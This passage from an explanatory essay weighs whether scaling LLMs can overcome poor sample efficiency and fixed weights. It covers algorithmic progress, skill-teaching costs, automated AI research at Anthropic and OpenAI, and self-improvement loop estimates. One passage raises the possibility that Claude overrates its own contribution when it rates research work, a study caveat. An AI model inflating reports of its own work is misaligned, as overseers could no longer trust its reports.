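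But researchers usually count any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. If a developer removes bad text from the training data and the model improves, the gain counts as algorithmic. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Even Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which predicts that AI progress will become extremely fast, acknowledges that better data may explain a large part of the measured gains.

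Saving compute is also different from needing fewer examples. Faster matrix multiplication shortens training, but the model still learns the same amount from each page. Patel is probably right that wider coverage explains a lot of recent progress, but the public evidence doesn't show how much. To find out, someone would have to teach several generations of models the same new skill and count the examples each one needed.

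### Limits that fell as models grew

People who expect scale to be enough can point to a long list of failed predictions about LLMs. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) describes several abilities that researchers once thought a system needed before it could learn language. These include working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and systematicity, such as being able to understand "John loves Mary" if you understand "Mary loves John". LLMs start training without these abilities and acquire them from language. They have also learned about cause and effect, which many researchers thought no system could learn by passive observation, let alone from text.

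The mathematical proofs of 2026 have also made a more recent doubt very hard to maintain. In late 2025, a sceptic could still ask why LLMs had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field.

This record is a good reason to doubt claims that LLMs will never acquire a particular skill. Larger models can get better at understanding cause and effect, for example, because it helps them predict text and so pretraining rewards it. The record is less relevant to fixed weights, because pretraining doesn't reward a model for being able to change its weights after release.

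### Abstractions in language

Lupyan and colleagues also make a positive argument for LLMs, which is that human intelligence depends heavily on concepts that earlier generations built into language. Almost anyone can learn a system of number words, though very few people could invent one. Adults who lack number words struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning and with understanding what other people think.

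If they are right, an LLM receives much of the same inheritance and doesn't have to discover numbers, contracts or double-entry bookkeeping for itself. Lupyan and colleagues predict that systems trained without language would struggle with analogies and with learning skills unrelated to survival. If so, David Silver's plan to do without human data would have a serious problem.

However, LLMs inherit only concepts that people have already put into words. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) quotes Sutton describing LLMs as a way of using massive computation but also of "putting in lots of human knowledge". Rogers adds that LLM-generated text can teach a format, such as how to lay out a summary, but that the facts must keep coming from people. This claim is too strong for mathematics, where a program can check a new result and developers can then train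 on it. It is more convincing for a new customs rule, which no model can deduce.

### When an inefficient learner is good enough

Patel doesn't think poor sample efficiency will stop LLMs from being enormously valuable. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training. An LLM can do this reading once, and millions of customers can then use what it learned.

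The cost of each use of a skill is roughly

F/n + m

where F is the cost of teaching the skill, n is the number of times the model uses it, and m is the cost of running the model each time. Suppose it costs $10 million to teach an LLM to fill in a standard customs declaration. If the model fills in a billion of them, the teaching costs one cent per form. But if only one shipping company needs the skill, and uses it 10,000 times, the teaching costs $1,000 per form. It would be much cheaper to have an employee learn it in a week.

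LLMs can therefore do very well on common tasks without learning as efficiently as people do. Rogers makes a similar point about language, where training covers frequent patterns well but not the many rare ones, which nobody has listed. But a common job can consist of rare tasks. Millions of people write software, but the shipping company's programmer spends much of her day on problems that arise only in its billing system. Patel counts software engineering among the jobs that involve unfamiliar problems every day. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI will make them more productive.

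Developers could try to collect data on the rare tasks too. Forethought suggests that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce 300 years of experience within four months. Companies may refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors, so Forethought also proposes exclusive deals, in which an AI company trains a private copy of its model for one customer. Such a deal wouldn't help much with today's methods, because one customer's records, such as a shipping company's, are a tiny dataset. Forethought assumes that AI systems will learn much more efficiently by the time companies make such deals.

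In the comments on his essay, Patel and a reader he called Nathan discussed whether this weakness matters. Nathan compared the focus on sample efficiency to the bad career strategy of working on your weaknesses instead of making the most of your strengths. He expected LLMs to transform the world without sample efficiency. Patel agreed that companies should keep scaling, but said that if models are this powerful without learning as people do, models that could learn that way would be "far scarier and wilder". The differences could therefore matter a great deal for future AI, even if companies can make a lot of money without removing them.

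### Could LLMs discover a better way to learn?

Patel says AI companies plan to automate AI research and have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. Adam Marblestone told Transformer that scaling might not solve continual learning directly, but an LLM "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher". He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks going beyond the methods they are built on will be too hard for LLMs.

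Systems that learn badly could, in principle, still work out how to learn well. One reader of Patel's essay called this plan circular, but another replied that it involves no contradiction, only a search that takes a lot of resources. A program can train a small model on a fixed amount of data and measure how much it learned, so an LLM could test thousands of ideas automatically. RL with verifiable rewards works best on this sort of task. The main risk is that an idea that works in a small model may not work in a large one.

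Forethought argues that a discovery made this way would be useful far outside the data centre, because learning algorithms transfer much better than the networks they train. For example, AlphaZero's method worked for several board games, and the transformer, developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. So an algorithm that LLMs developed on coding and mathematics might also learn to handle customs forms from a few examples.

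But inefficient learning, the weakness that automated researchers are supposed to fix, would also slow them down. LLMs understand the transformer because they have trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an LLM invented a replacement, there would be only a few papers by the inventor to learn from, which wouldn't be enough for an inefficient learner. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". It expects companies to make up for the missing material, for example by generating large numbers of practice examples, and thinks progress would slow but not stop. It is less sure that AI research can be automated in the first place, because that may take data on nearly every part of a researcher's work, and there is far less data showing good research judgement than there is code.

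### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic published its first measurements of automated research in September 2026. They use a scale from Epoch that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close direction, and AL4 as AI completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic describes AL4 as "leading" the work.

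Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

Claude also produced these ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and Slack messages and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, both copies may do so. The share of work that Claude leads is also different from its share of the ideas that improve models.

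OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. However, in the preceding months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI warns that research as a whole is probably not speeding up as much as these figures suggest.

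One reason is that the slowest step limits the whole process. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and an agent makes it ten times faster, the researcher gets only 1.8 times as much done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of Claude's code is already the bottleneck at Anthropic. A shortage of computing power for experiments could have the same effect.

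OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a more than 60 percent chance that AI research will need no human involvement by the end of 2028. Even if an AI could build its successor by itself, the successor might still be an LLM with fixed weights.

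### Is AI progress sustaining itself?

Better models speed up research, which leads to better models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this loop would have to be to keep accelerating without more people or computing power:

1. A new model scores one ECI point more than the last one and makes research 15 percent more productive.
2. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled annually. The calculation therefore assumes that 15 percent more effort eventually makes algorithms 15 percent more efficient.
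3. Algorithms that are 15 percent more efficient are worth 15 percent more compute, which adds about 6.5 × 0.15, or one ECI point.
4. That point speeds up research again, and the cycle continues.

If a point raises productivity by less than 15 percent, each round adds less than the one before and the effect fades. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive over a period when its score rose by 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point, so each point leads to a little over half a point more. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

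These numbers are very rough. The 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful, so the current figure could be higher. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same loop, adds that AI can progress rapidly without this kind of self-amplification, so fast progress does not prove that self-amplification has begun.

Even a self-sustaining loop might leave LLMs' way of learning unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms run faster, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. AI could improve quickly at tasks that a program can check while making little progress on learning efficiently in new environments. But they also think a system searching for higher benchmark scores might come across an algorithm that learns from little data and updates its weights during use, which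 would remove two of the main differences.

### Will a new method arrive soon anyway?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people shouldn't feel reassured even if LLMs never become AGI. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he estimates how soon researchers might find something as important as the transformer. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In a common form of the rule, the chance of waiting at least t more years is

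T / (T + t)

where T is the number of years so far. The transformer was nine years old, so there is a 50 percent chance of a comparable advance within nine more years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the 25 percent point is about five years away.

He expects companies to adopt a new method quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but much of that time went into building larger models, and the data centres now exist. He also thinks companies will keep using LLMs for as long as scaling works, then try other ideas and continue from wherever LLMs stopped.

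Lindy's law is a very crude guide, since it uses only one number and leaves out everything people know about the problem. And an advance as important as the transformer might have nothing to do with continual learning or sample efficiency. Alexander's figures are best taken as a reason not to assume that a new method must be decades away.

Steven Byrnes agrees that a new method could arrive suddenly, but he doesn't think LLMs will find it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that they will help researchers the way Google, PyTorch (a software library for training neural networks) and online paper archives do. That comparison looks weaker now that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. But most of that work probably improves LLMs by known methods, and Byrnes's prediction is about finding a new one.

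Byrnes also rejects the idea that a new method would continue the trend. He guesses that it would take zero to 30 person-years to turn the method from something that seems irrelevant into an AI far better than people at almost everything. If so, Alexander's advice to extrapolate from LLMs would fail badly. Byrnes thinks it hardly matters whether a person or an LLM discovers the method, because the resulting AI would be equally powerful.

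### Where leading researchers stand on scaling

Yann LeCun said before leaving Meta in 2025 that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". His claim in October 2026 about the advantages of a small model suggests he hasn't changed his mind.

Ilya Sutskever's work on image recognition in 2012 helped show how much scale could achieve. In 2025, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was now returning to "the age of research again, just with big computers". He and LeCun both spoke before the strongest results in games and mathematics. Those results are better evidence about solving new problems than about continual learning.

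Demis Hassabis is less certain, giving even odds that one or two big ideas are missing. In an interview that Transformer quoted in 2026, he said existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation". Companies that rely heavily on scaling are looking for new ideas too. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, to study new architectures.
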